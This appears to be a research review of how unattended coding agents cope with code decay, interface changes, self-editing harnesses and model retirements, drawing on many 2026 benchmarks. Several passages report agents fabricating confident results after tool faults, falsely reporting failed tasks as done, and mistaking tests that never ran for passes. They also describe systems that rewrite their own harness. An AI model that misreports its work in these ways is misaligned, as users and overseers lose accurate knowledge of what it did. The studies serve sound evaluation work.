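Another comparison in FeatureArc suggests such damage more directly. The agent passed a stage's tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time if it had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% of the time if it had failed it. Part of this gap must come from difficulty, since a feature that is hard at one stage is likely to be hard at the next. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in chains of dependent bug fixes, where success per bug dropped by up to 70% at the deepest positions.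 They caution that some later tests check requirements that no agent could have inferred from the earlier bug reports.

### Does the code itself get worse?

Early mistakes could damage later work through what programmers call technical debt. An agent may write code that passes today's tests but is so tangled that later changes take more effort and go wrong more often.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, looked for it in programs that agents had written from scratch. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. It first handles only Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, then searches by the structure of the code, and finally adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that starts by writing Python-specific logic throughout the program has to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe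 only the program's external behavior, so the agent makes every decision about its internal design.

Orlanski and colleagues measured how far complexity had collected in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. They give each function a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

where $\text{CC}$ is the number of independent paths through the function and $\text{SLOC}$ is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a program with one 100-line function with 20 paths (mass 200) and five 25-line functions with 4 paths each (mass 20 apiece) has an erosion of $200/300 \approx 67\%$.

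Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose during 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as redundant as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. When agents were told to write clean code, their code started out better but deteriorated at the same rate. Those instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

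No agent fully solved any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Without the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints, that figure rises to 28.1%, so at least one older requirement was failing at about half of the checkpoints where its new work was fully correct. The grading is strict because it includes hidden edge cases that the agent has to guess from the specification. On the core tests alone, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of checkpoints.

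These results show that agents' code deteriorates as it grows, but not that the deterioration causes the failures. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last, but a larger program with more requirements would cost more to extend no matter who wrote it. To find the cause, researchers would have to give an agent the same task twice, once on its own code and once on somebody else's.

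### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Most changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in one file. Before using a sequence, the researchers applied the developers' own three changes in order and checked after each one that the tests for earlier changes still passed, except where a later change had deliberately redefined the behaviour. If one of those tests failed during the experiment, the agent's code must have been responsible.

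An agent then did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the code the developers had left and once from the code the agent had left after the earlier tasks. The instruction, model, time limits and hidden tests were identical, and each task began in a fresh session. The first task has the same starting code in both settings, so any difference there shows how much the results vary by chance. That difference was 1.8 points, in favour of the runs where agents went on to build on their own code.

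Pan and colleagues compared 1,996 pairs of runs across five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and they did worse in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap was 4.0 points at the second task and 7.2 at the third. When all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points, with success falling from 33.6% to 19.6%.

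They then divided the pairs by the state of the code that the agent had left for itself.

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference (points) | Difference on the new task alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
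| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes all earlier tests, and the next task is not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Success here means passing the new task's tests and all earlier ones. When the agent's code passed every earlier test, the disadvantage disappeared. The confidence interval for the last row runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so a disadvantage of more than half a point is unlikely. When the code already failed a test, agents almost never fixed the failure. They also solved the new task less often, even though nobody had asked them to fix the old fault.

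One project in SWE-Maintain reads diffs, files that list the changes between two versions of a text. The first task was to add a helper that accepts a diff as a string. The developers wrapped the string so that the program could read it like an open file. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead split the string into lines, which dropped the line-ending characters, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make the main part of the program accept strings too. The agent wrapped the string correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it found and reused its line-splitting code and failed in the same way.

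### Bad code or inherited failures?

Pan and colleagues found that working on their own code did not harm agents' results when that code passed its tests. If the main problem were that agents write code that is hard to work on, the harm should appear even then, so this is the best evidence so far that inherited failures are the main cause. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text that models process) on its own code.

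Bad code can pass its tests and still cause failures later. Another project in SWE-Maintain reads crontab entries, the lines that schedule jobs on a server. The agent had to make it work with Python 3, in which two built-in names no longer exist. The developers defined replacements for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task touched. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next one. But new code from the project's history then relied on the developers' replacements, and 8 of 10 tests failed at the third task, which was unrelated to Python 3. Among the 619 pairs in the table's last row, the agent failed only on its own code in 36 cases and only on the developers' code in 53. Cases in which the agent's own earlier work helped it therefore offset failures like the crontab one.

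The result may not extend to long histories. After three small changes, developers have still written almost all of a project's code, but an agent that had maintained its own harness for years might be working mostly with its own code. On tasks that models had solved, Chen and colleagues found that all 20 models' code scored lower than the developers' on the maintainability index, a standard measure based partly on complexity. Pan and colleagues found no properties of an agent's changes that predict later failure, but their 36 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. Inherited failures probably explain nearly all of the drop in performance over a few changes, but nobody has measured whether they still do over a hundred.

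### What an agent's own tests can catch

The two explanations lead to different advice. If the code itself were the problem, an agent would have to spend effort simplifying it, and the prompt results in SlopCodeBench suggest that asking for clean code only delays the decline. Inherited failures look easier to prevent. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests from all earlier tasks before declaring a new one finished. The agents in their experiment could not do this because the tests were hidden, but an unattended agent can keep every test it has written for its own program.

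Agents seldom recheck their earlier work unprompted. Wang and colleagues found that after a stage failed, agents did not notice the error during the next stage in 94.9% of cases, and that the tests they wrote rarely covered earlier stages. Deng and colleagues found the best scores among agents that ran tests regularly but in moderation, and the worst among agents that repeatedly edited the same files without testing. This is a correlation across a handful of models, so better models may simply test more sensibly.

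Rerunning old tests only reveals regressions, where something that used to work has broken. Many failures in SWE-Maintain are not regressions, because the agent never solved the earlier task. Averaged over the ten combinations, the agents failed about 57% of first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks began with a failure of this kind. In 28% of the cases with an inherited failure, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In the diff-reading project, the agent had misunderstood what the code should do, and a test it wrote itself might have contained the same misunderstanding and passed.

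This limit matters less for an agent that only has to keep its program running. Most tasks in these benchmarks add new behaviour, which the agent has to work out. A forced change usually requires the old behaviour to continue, and the agent can record that behaviour while it still works. The example agent could save 50 emails and the senders, dates and text that its current code extracts from them. After it updates the email package, it can run the saved emails through the new code and compare the results. This would catch a package that had started to return dates in another time zone. It would not help with something that has no recorded past, such as a service's new login procedure, or with faults that build up outside the code, in the agent's memory or goals.

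An agent can also limit the damage by changing its code less often. SWE-CI's 233 days contain 71 commits because people wanted to improve their projects. The example agent has pinned its 40 packages and needs no new features, so it edits its harness only when a change to a service or the model requires it. If that happens three times in a year, the agent makes about as many changes as one sequence in SWE-Maintain contains, and each could introduce a regression.

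## Can an agent notice that it has broken and repair its own program?

In the benchmarks so far, the agent received a task and was graded with tests that somebody else had written. An unattended agent gets neither, so when something it relies on changes, it has to notice the fault, find the cause, edit its code, test the edit, restart on the new version, and return to the old version if the edit was bad.

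### One renamed field

Suppose the example agent asks its web-search service every morning for articles from the last 24 hours. Its code puts the date limit in a field named `since`, and one day the service renames that field `published_after`.

If the service rejects unrecognized fields, the next search fails with an error that names `since`. The harness passes the error to the model, which reads the service's documentation and fixes the program by changing one word. A new required parameter would cause a similar failure, with an error naming the missing parameter. This is the easiest kind of directed repair, except that there is no bug report.

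If the service ignores unknown fields, the search succeeds and returns articles of any date. The agent then summarises last year's news as if it were today's. This is a silent failure, a fault that produces wrong or empty results without an error message. To notice it, the agent would have to compare the articles' dates with the date it asked for, and nothing prompts it to.

Some commercial services do behave like this. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes sending deliberately malformed requests to commercial APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service). It uses the term "silent drop" for cases where the service discards a filter and returns a plausible but overly broad result. Four of the five endpoints it tested for this ignored an unrecognized parameter, though that sample is tiny. A more useful finding is that 44 of 61 violations failed silently when the documentation stated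 the rule only in prose, compared with none of 111 when the rule was in a form that a program could check.

Small services built for agents change quickly. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to describe its tools to a model. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,869 hosted MCP servers every week for 12 weeks, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. It also compared old and new releases of 515 published servers. The latest releases had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. An established email or payment company probably changes its interface much less often, because paying customers would complain.

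### Noticing the fault

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and made one tool malfunction once in most runs. The tool sometimes returned an error, for example because it no longer accepted a parameter's name, and sometimes a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. When a renamed parameter caused an error, they noticed it as often as a timeout.

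They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. False alarms are also dangerous for an agent that can edit its own program, because it may "repair" code that works.

Stronger models also recover poorly from tool faults. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when every tool worked, but only about 6% when one tool returned silently corrupted data. Among the six open-weight models tested, ordinary task success rose about 18 points with a tenfold increase in model size, but recovery from faults rose only 5 points.

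It is unclear how much a warning in the prompt helps. Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check every result, and detection barely changed. Zhu and colleagues warned the agent that tools might fail and listed ways to recover, which raised Sonnet's success with silent faults from about 6% to 25–28%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved even more, from 7% to 43% on silent faults that disappeared after one call. The results may differ because the longer warning was better, and Kraishan tested his line on only two versions of one small model. Zhu and colleagues used their warning only in runs where a tool did fail, so their experiment doesn't show how many false alarms it would cause when tools work.

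An agent that misses a fault may invent results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that, in runs with a fault, agents recovered correctly 19% to 68% of the time and ended with a confident fabrication 6% to 26% of the time. Fabrication started when the agent accepted the faulty data before retrying anything.

The example agent would meet the renamed field every morning, which should make it more likely to notice the change eventually. If it had an independent 59% chance of noticing each time, it would notice within three mornings about 93% of the time. But the chances are probably far from independent, because each apparent success gives the agent another reason to trust the old call.

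### Past success discourages checking

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with small calendar, task-list and mail services. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and put the participants in a field named `attendees`, as the service required. The service then renamed the field `guests`. For the next meeting, the agent received a tool definition that listed `guests`, but it still wrote `attendees`. The service accepted the request and stored a meeting without participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the event.

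Across six models, agents with no earlier experience of the service succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks when the documentation was complete, while agents that had learned the old version succeeded in only 26% to 49%. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not the interface had changed. In 347 of the 348 failed runs in this setting, the agent ended by reporting that the task was done.

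Success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Saving the experience in a memory file or a reusable script also preserved the mistake, although notes did less harm than the full conversation. An agent that has run the same search for two years is therefore worse off than a newly installed one. The services were small and synthetic, and none of the six models is among the strongest now available, so the exact rates may not hold for real services or stronger models. The habit of skipping checks that have never found anything probably will, to some degree, because it saves effort.

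Xu and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Added to the final task | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| A notice that the service has been updated | 50% | not reported |
| An instruction, beside the request, to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| An instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

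The result for the update notice is discouraging for an unattended agent, because a provider's email about a coming change is much the same thing. The instruction to read the documentation worked only when placed next to the request. In the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), it lowered success to 29%. Reading back the result worked in both settings, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. It also works only for actions that store something to read back. A search stores nothing, so the example agent would have to check the returned articles against its own request.

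### Checks in ordinary code

A program can run some of these checks every time, no matter how often they have passed before. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) put a validator written in ordinary code between a model and its tools. It compared each call with the tool's current definition and, if the call did not match, gave the model a list of the errors and one chance to correct it. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, this recovered 19 of 22 tasks that interface changes had broken on one benchmark and 33 of 45 on another, without breaking any correct calls. Simply letting the model try again recovered very few tasks.

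A validator like this would catch `attendees`, because the current definition lists only `guests`. It would miss a change in what a value means. For example, Xu and colleagues also reversed a priority scale, making 4 the highest priority instead of 1, without changing the definition. A validator also needs a current definition to compare with, which MCP servers supply but many older services do not.

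For the search service, a few lines of code could reject any article older than the requested date. This rule works even if the service publishes no definition. But someone has to think of it beforehand, and each such rule covers one kind of fault. The simplest general rules look for changes in volume, such as a news feed returning nothing three days in a row.

### Finding the cause

Once an agent knows that something is wrong, it has to locate the fault. Researchers test this on agents that do the work of site reliability engineers, the people who keep online services running. *SREGym* (2026) creates 90 failures in a live system and adds harmless disturbances that the agent must tell apart from the real cause. It checks the agent's diagnosis and fix separately. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays 754 recorded failures of 57 types. In its tests of eleven models, agents could name the right component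 and fault without having gathered the evidence for that diagnosis.

An agent can rely on guessing if it can test the fix, since a wrong guess will fail the test. Guessing is riskier for a silent fault, where the wrong fix may appear to work. Both benchmarks also start after somebody has noticed the failure, so the agent skips the step that the studies of silent faults found hardest.

Agents can perform worse when interfaces change, even if nothing is broken. Liu and colleagues had a model modify 123 tool servers over several rounds while keeping the original functions working. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4's score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 after five rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools hurt performance the most, and removing them had little effect.

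In one example, the agent had to list morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. On the original server, it asked for all trains between the two cities. The revised description mentioned station codes, so the agent looked up the codes, searched between one pair of stations, and missed trains from the others. Another model scored the results. In a check on real servers, Liu and colleagues compared current versions with older ones, and agents did worse on the older ones. This shows that the version matters, but not that newer interfaces are harder to use.

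### Testing an edit without a judge

The agent must now decide whether to trust its candidate repair. Checking that a search returns articles can't show that the search service is fixed, because articles also came back while the date limit was being ignored.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how often such tests pass wrong repairs. They collected 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside the browser) and the database SQLite, many of which raise no error. After one Python upgrade, for example, a label that used to print as `Priority.HIGH` prints as `3`. They listed possible repairs for each change, ran them all, and recorded which wrong ones passed each test. Tests on typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written by a researcher from the release note to exercise the changed behaviour, cut this to 6.5%,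 and the tests wrongly rejected only about 1% of correct repairs.

In the example, the extra test would be a search with a date limit on a subject that has plenty of older articles. The agent can learn from the release note which behaviour to test, and a cheap model that saw the note but not the repair wrote inputs that worked nearly as well as the researcher's. Tests written by the repairing models helped less, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

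The method has two limits. First, when models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a list, the extra input still caught most of the wrong programs by two open-weight models but missed 48% of those by GPT-5.6-luna. Second, Chen and colleagues obtained the right answers by running the old program on the old version of Python, Node.js or SQLite, which is impossible with an outside service that has already changed. In that case, the agent needs answers it saved earlier, such as the 50 stored emails suggested for the email package, and those should include some unusual ones.

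Agents can also mistake a test that did not run for one that passed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studied coding agents whose instruction file named a test folder that no longer existed. The test command collected no tests, so the agents' work could appear to have passed. An unattended agent can easily cause this problem by reorganising its own files, so its test script should also check that the number of tests has not dropped.

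### Agents that edit their own harness

Since 2025, researchers have built coding agents that rewrite the program they run on. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which began as a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. It ran for 80 rounds and kept an archive of its versions. In each round, the system picked a version, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version read logs of its benchmark runs, proposed a new feature and changed its own code. The new version then attempted 10 benchmark tasks, and stronger versions went on to 50 and 200.

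The table compares this system with an earlier and a later one. The figures for the two older systems come from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), and those for the newest come from *Self-Harness* (2026). SWE-bench is a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, with hidden tests.

| System | What it may edit | How it selects edits | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | All its code | Benchmark score | 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench Verified |
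| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | All its code | Benchmark score; better versions have more descendants | 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench |
| Self-Harness (2026) | Preset components | Regression tests on benchmark tasks | 18.0% to 36.7% with Qwen3.5; 46.1% to 57.0% with GLM-5 |

The gains are large, and some of the edits are ones an unattended agent needs. Self-Harness, for example, improved how Qwen3.5 handles missing files, retries and tool errors. But people supplied the scoring in every case. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) compares eight such systems, all of which select their edits on benchmark tasks. None had to decide for itself whether it was working properly. Testing each edit on dozens of tasks would also cost more than the example agent could pay from its prepaid balance.

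*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states the usual rule formally. If $A_k$ is the current agent and $c$ a proposed edit, then

$$A_{k+1} = \begin{cases} A_k \oplus c & \text{if validation shows a gain} \\ A_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A_k \oplus c$ is the agent with the edit applied. The rule is safe for improvements, because an agent that rejects every edit stays as good as it was. After a forced change, though, the current agent no longer works. Rejecting every edit leaves it broken, and almost any edit counts as a gain, including one that hides the error and returns wrong data. An agent repairing itself should therefore compare the new version with saved results from before the break.

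A self-editing agent can damage the code it uses to edit itself. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) notes that systems able to rewrite their own optimiser need strict isolation so that the search does not break itself. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating such edits like changes to a safety-critical program, with regression tests, a trial on a small share of the work, and a way to roll back. *Raven* (2026), an agent framework with a self-editing component, keeps its evaluator fixed while the harness changes. An unattended agent could get most of these protections with little effort by editing a second copy of its program while the original keeps running.

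### The circularity argument

The hardest case is a fault in the model call or the harness. The agent needs both to reason about a repair, so it cannot repair either one when it breaks, even if its model is very good at fixing code.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but how many faults it covers depends on the design of the harness:

| What has failed | What the agent can still do | What could restore it |
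|---|---|---|
| A service, and the harness catches the error | Reason and act | The agent itself |
| A service, and the error crashes the harness | Nothing | Code that skips the failing call |
| The harness, after the agent's own bad edit | Nothing | A saved earlier version |
| Access to the model | Run the harness, without reasoning | A substitute model chosen in advance |
| The harness's ability to read the model's replies | Reason, but not act | A saved earlier version, if the agent's own edit caused the fault; otherwise a second way of reading replies |

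*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a case of the last kind. A harness requires replies in a fixed format, a model upgrade slightly changes the style of the output, and the code that reads the replies crashes repeatedly. The model might describe the fault correctly, but the harness could not carry out its advice.

A failure in an outside service can also stop an agent from repairing itself. If the search service starts to return an error that the harness does not catch, the loop crashes before the error reaches the model, and a simple restart leads to the same crash the next morning. If the harness catches every service error and passes it to the model, the agent can handle most outside changes itself. Only the model and the harness's core loop are then beyond its ability to repair.

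### Fallbacks prepared in advance

The reply to the circularity argument is that recovery need not involve reasoning. Ordinary code can restart a crashed program, restore the last version that worked, or try the next model on a list. Someone does the reasoning earlier, while everything still works, and stores the result as a rule. Operators of conventional software have relied on such rules for decades.

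Each kind of preparation covers different faults. A saved earlier version undoes a bad edit but doesn't help with a forced change, because the old version fails too. A list of substitute models helps when a provider drops one of them, but not when the harness itself is broken. A second agent on the same server could read the first one's logs and write a new repair, which no stored rule can do. There is some evidence that a second model also helps with silent faults. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a monitoring model that checked the structured output of tools increased correct recovery and reduced fabrication. But if two agents share a model, access key and account balance, losing any one of these stops both.

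The reply also assumes that ordinary code can detect when to act. A running process is a poor signal, since an agent can start every cycle on time and get nothing done. A better check is whether the last cycle produced something, such as a sent message or a saved file. But if the service has an hour's outage after the agent has correctly adapted to the new `published_after` field, a careless rule might restore the older version, which uses `since` and no longer works. The saved version has to be updated after every successful repair. It must also be able to read whatever the newer version has written to the agent's memory, which may not be possible if the file format has changed.

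Fallbacks also break over time, because the substitute model may be withdrawn or its key may expire. If an unused fallback has a 20% chance of breaking each year, it has a 64% chance of still working after two years ($0.8^2$). An agent that tries its fallback once a month would find the fault while its main model still worked, and could then repair the fallback as an ordinary coding task.

An operator who expected to leave might prepare all this, but one who died or lost interest probably would not. A coding agent with write access to its own server can write such rules, since they are short and common in public code. The self-editing systems show that agents can add useful safeguards when a benchmark rewards doing so. None of the studies above tested whether an agent prepares for the loss of its own model or harness without being asked.

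## How often are models retired, and what stops working when they are?

A substitute model helps only if the agent or its harness switches to it in time. Providers usually announce retirement dates in advance, which is not the case for most other forced changes.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, such as its Codex models for coding. It may retire preview models, which have "preview" in their names, on as little as two weeks' notice. It may also give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and requests to a model fail once it is retired.

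Google's rules are looser. *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest date on which each model might shut down. Google promises to announce the exact date beforehand but doesn't say how much notice it will give, except for preview models, which get at least two weeks.

Providers do not always keep to these minimums. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for models that do not look like specialised variants, and OpenAI's deprecation table gives no reason. Google announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February 2026 and shut it down 11 days later. Anthropic has kept to its rule, but its notices have become shorter. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 got about six months' notice in 2025, while its five most recent announcements gave 60 to 62 days.

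Providers send these notices by email, so an abandoned agent's notice may go to an inbox that nobody reads. OpenAI also puts a model's shutdown date in a field that a program can request along with the list of models. A few lines of code in the harness could check that field every day.

### How long models last

The table gives the lifetimes of six models. Most of the OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a community-maintained site that tracks when products lose support.

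| Model | Released | Shutdown | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 43 months | 184 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months | 183 days |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 7 months | 92 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | 14 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months | 103 days |
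| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | Under 4 months | 11 days |

The recent general-purpose models last 14 to 16 months, about a third as long as GPT-4. Specialised and preview models last much less. By late November 2026, OpenAI had announced no retirement date for GPT-5.2, the general model released a week before GPT-5.2-Codex. If OpenAI gives the promised six months' notice, GPT-5.2 will last at least 17 months, more than twice as long as the coding variant. An operator who picked the coding variant because the agent writes code would have unintentionally chosen a model that is retired sooner.

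Few agents start on the day their model is released, so most have only part of its lifetime left. If the operator of the example agent had set it up with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 June 2026 and then disappeared, the agent would have had six months before the model was retired.

Newer models are not guaranteed to stay available for long either. For each active model, Anthropic publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire that model, and the latest of these dates is 7 October 2027. An agent abandoned in late 2026 could therefore lose access to its model within a year, whichever Claude model it uses.

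### When the old name still works

Programs request models by name, and requests for a retired model do not always fail. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it pointed the name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so requests still worked but a different model answered them. Since 8 October 2026, it has also routed requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Published retirement dates can be unreliable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example. In 2025, Google Cloud listed the model's retirement for 17 June 2026, and in April 2026 it moved the date to 16 October. Before the new date, users in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported that Gemini 2.5 models had suddenly begun to return "no longer available" errors. Several users' applications went offline until the models came back during the same discussion. In September, Google restricted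 the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them and said it would keep serving the models until further notice.

On 2 November, Google announced that from 1 December 2026 it will route all requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charge the newer model's rates, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements. Google also lists changes that may break existing programs, including the removal of some settings. An agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore keep working, possibly at a different cost, or fail because its requests use a removed setting.

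Some operators have models replaced automatically by requesting an alias such as `gemini-flash-latest`. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before moving this alias to each new release. The alias protects the agent from model retirements, but the next model may cost more. In the forum post *Prepaid credits depleted ~10x faster than expected*, a user reported that the alias had moved to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had token prices about five times higher. The new model also reasoned before answering by default, and Google billed the reasoning as output. The user's requests were meant to return about 50 tokens each, but some used hundreds or thousands more. This is one customer's account, but Google did release Gemini 3.6 Flash on the day the user says the charges began to rise.

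A tenfold increase in cost could be as serious as a retirement for the example agent, which runs on a prepaid balance. A balance that would have lasted 20 months would last two, and no request would fail until the money ran out.

### Retired models that remain available

Providers retire models because each one they serve uses computing capacity. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. It also promises to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company could therefore bring a retired model back, but agents cannot use the model unless it does.

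Anthropic has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, in service. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid users can still use it on Anthropic's chat website, and developers can apply for API access. Anthropic makes no such promise for other models. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but the customer has to contact the sales team. Somebody has to request access in both cases, and OpenAI's dedicated capacity probably costs far more than a small agent can pay.

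A model may also last longer on another platform. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude models on their own clouds and set their own retirement dates. Retirement dates have also differed between Google's two platforms for Gemini. A user asking about the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* found 20 October 2026 on one and no announced date on the other. An agent would need an account on the other platform to switch to it. Open-weight models are the main exception to retirement, because nobody can withdraw a copy that the agent already has.

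Other hosted features disappear too. OpenAI plans to shut down its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, so an agent that keeps its standing instructions there will lose them even if its model still works. A fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further on its own data, stops working when its base model is retired. OpenAI will also stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, so an agent that loses a fine-tuned model after that date cannot use that service to rebuild it.

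### What happened to applications that relied on retired models

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how public software projects responded to retirements. Kim searched GitHub commit messages for the name of a retired model or service together with a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026.

Kim then matched the commits to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This step removed commits that mentioned a retiring model only because they moved a project onto it, such as a switch from Gemini 1.5 to 2.0. It left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down.

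Keyword matching can pick up commits that aren't migrations, so two researchers from Kim's group independently read 300 of the commits. They agreed that only 62% were migrations. The others included commits that updated a list of models or mentioned a model's name for an unrelated reason. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, and correcting for this raised Kim's estimate of the share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

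The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the migrations made after the shutdown, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

The paper's abstract describes the 82% as migrations made after the application had started failing, which is a stronger claim than the hand-checked sample supports. Of the genuine late migrations, the two readers classed 40% as repairs to a live application, 45% as planned changes with no breakage mentioned, and 14% as tidying a list of models. So about a third of all migrations were clearly repairs. The true share is probably higher, because programmers often omit the symptom from a commit message. But some of the late projects were not in use, and others had already stopped calling the model and were only cleaning up their code.

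### Does longer notice help?

Kim estimated that 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. This fits Anthropic's shorter notices. A regression that left out Google related the length of notice to the odds of migrating late. If $p$ is the probability that a migration comes after shutdown and $N$ is the notice in days, then

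$$\frac{p}{1-p} \propto N^{-1.36}$$

Doubling the notice would therefore cut the odds of a late migration by about 61%, since $2^{-1.36} \approx 0.39$.

That estimate depends heavily on one retirement. The Assistants API, an OpenAI service for building agents, shut down on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice, and only 14% of the observed migrations were late. The next table groups the retirements that Kim lists individually. The shares are not corrected for false matches.

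| Retirements | Notice | Commits | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six by Anthropic | 60 to 114 days | 1,756 | 86% |
| Five OpenAI models or model groups | 179 to 234 days | 369 | 78% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | 217 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A movable date | 1,053 | 47% |

Excluding the Assistants API, OpenAI's notices were about three times as long as most of Anthropic's, but its share of late migrations was only eight percentage points lower. Apart from notice, the Assistants API also differs from the others because leaving it meant rewriting code rather than changing a name, which may have encouraged people to plan, as Kim points out.

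The 14% is also too low, because Kim collected the data only about a month after the shutdown. If late migrations from the Assistants API happen at the same pace as the others, about a quarter of them had happened by then, and the final share would be nearer 38%. Longer notice probably helps, but the study cannot show how much, and most of the projects moved late even with six months' notice.

Google's movable shutdown date had a different effect. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Kim found a steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July 2026, with no increase just before or after the shutdown. In the week after three of Anthropic's retirements, commits rose to about 25 times their earlier weekly level.

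### Silent failures after a retirement

In the simplest case, a request to a retired model returns a "not found" error, as happened to yongrean's agent, and the feature that needed the model stops working. But many programs contain an exception handler, code that catches errors so that one failed request does not crash the whole program. The handler must return something in place of the model's answer, and that substitute can look like a normal answer.

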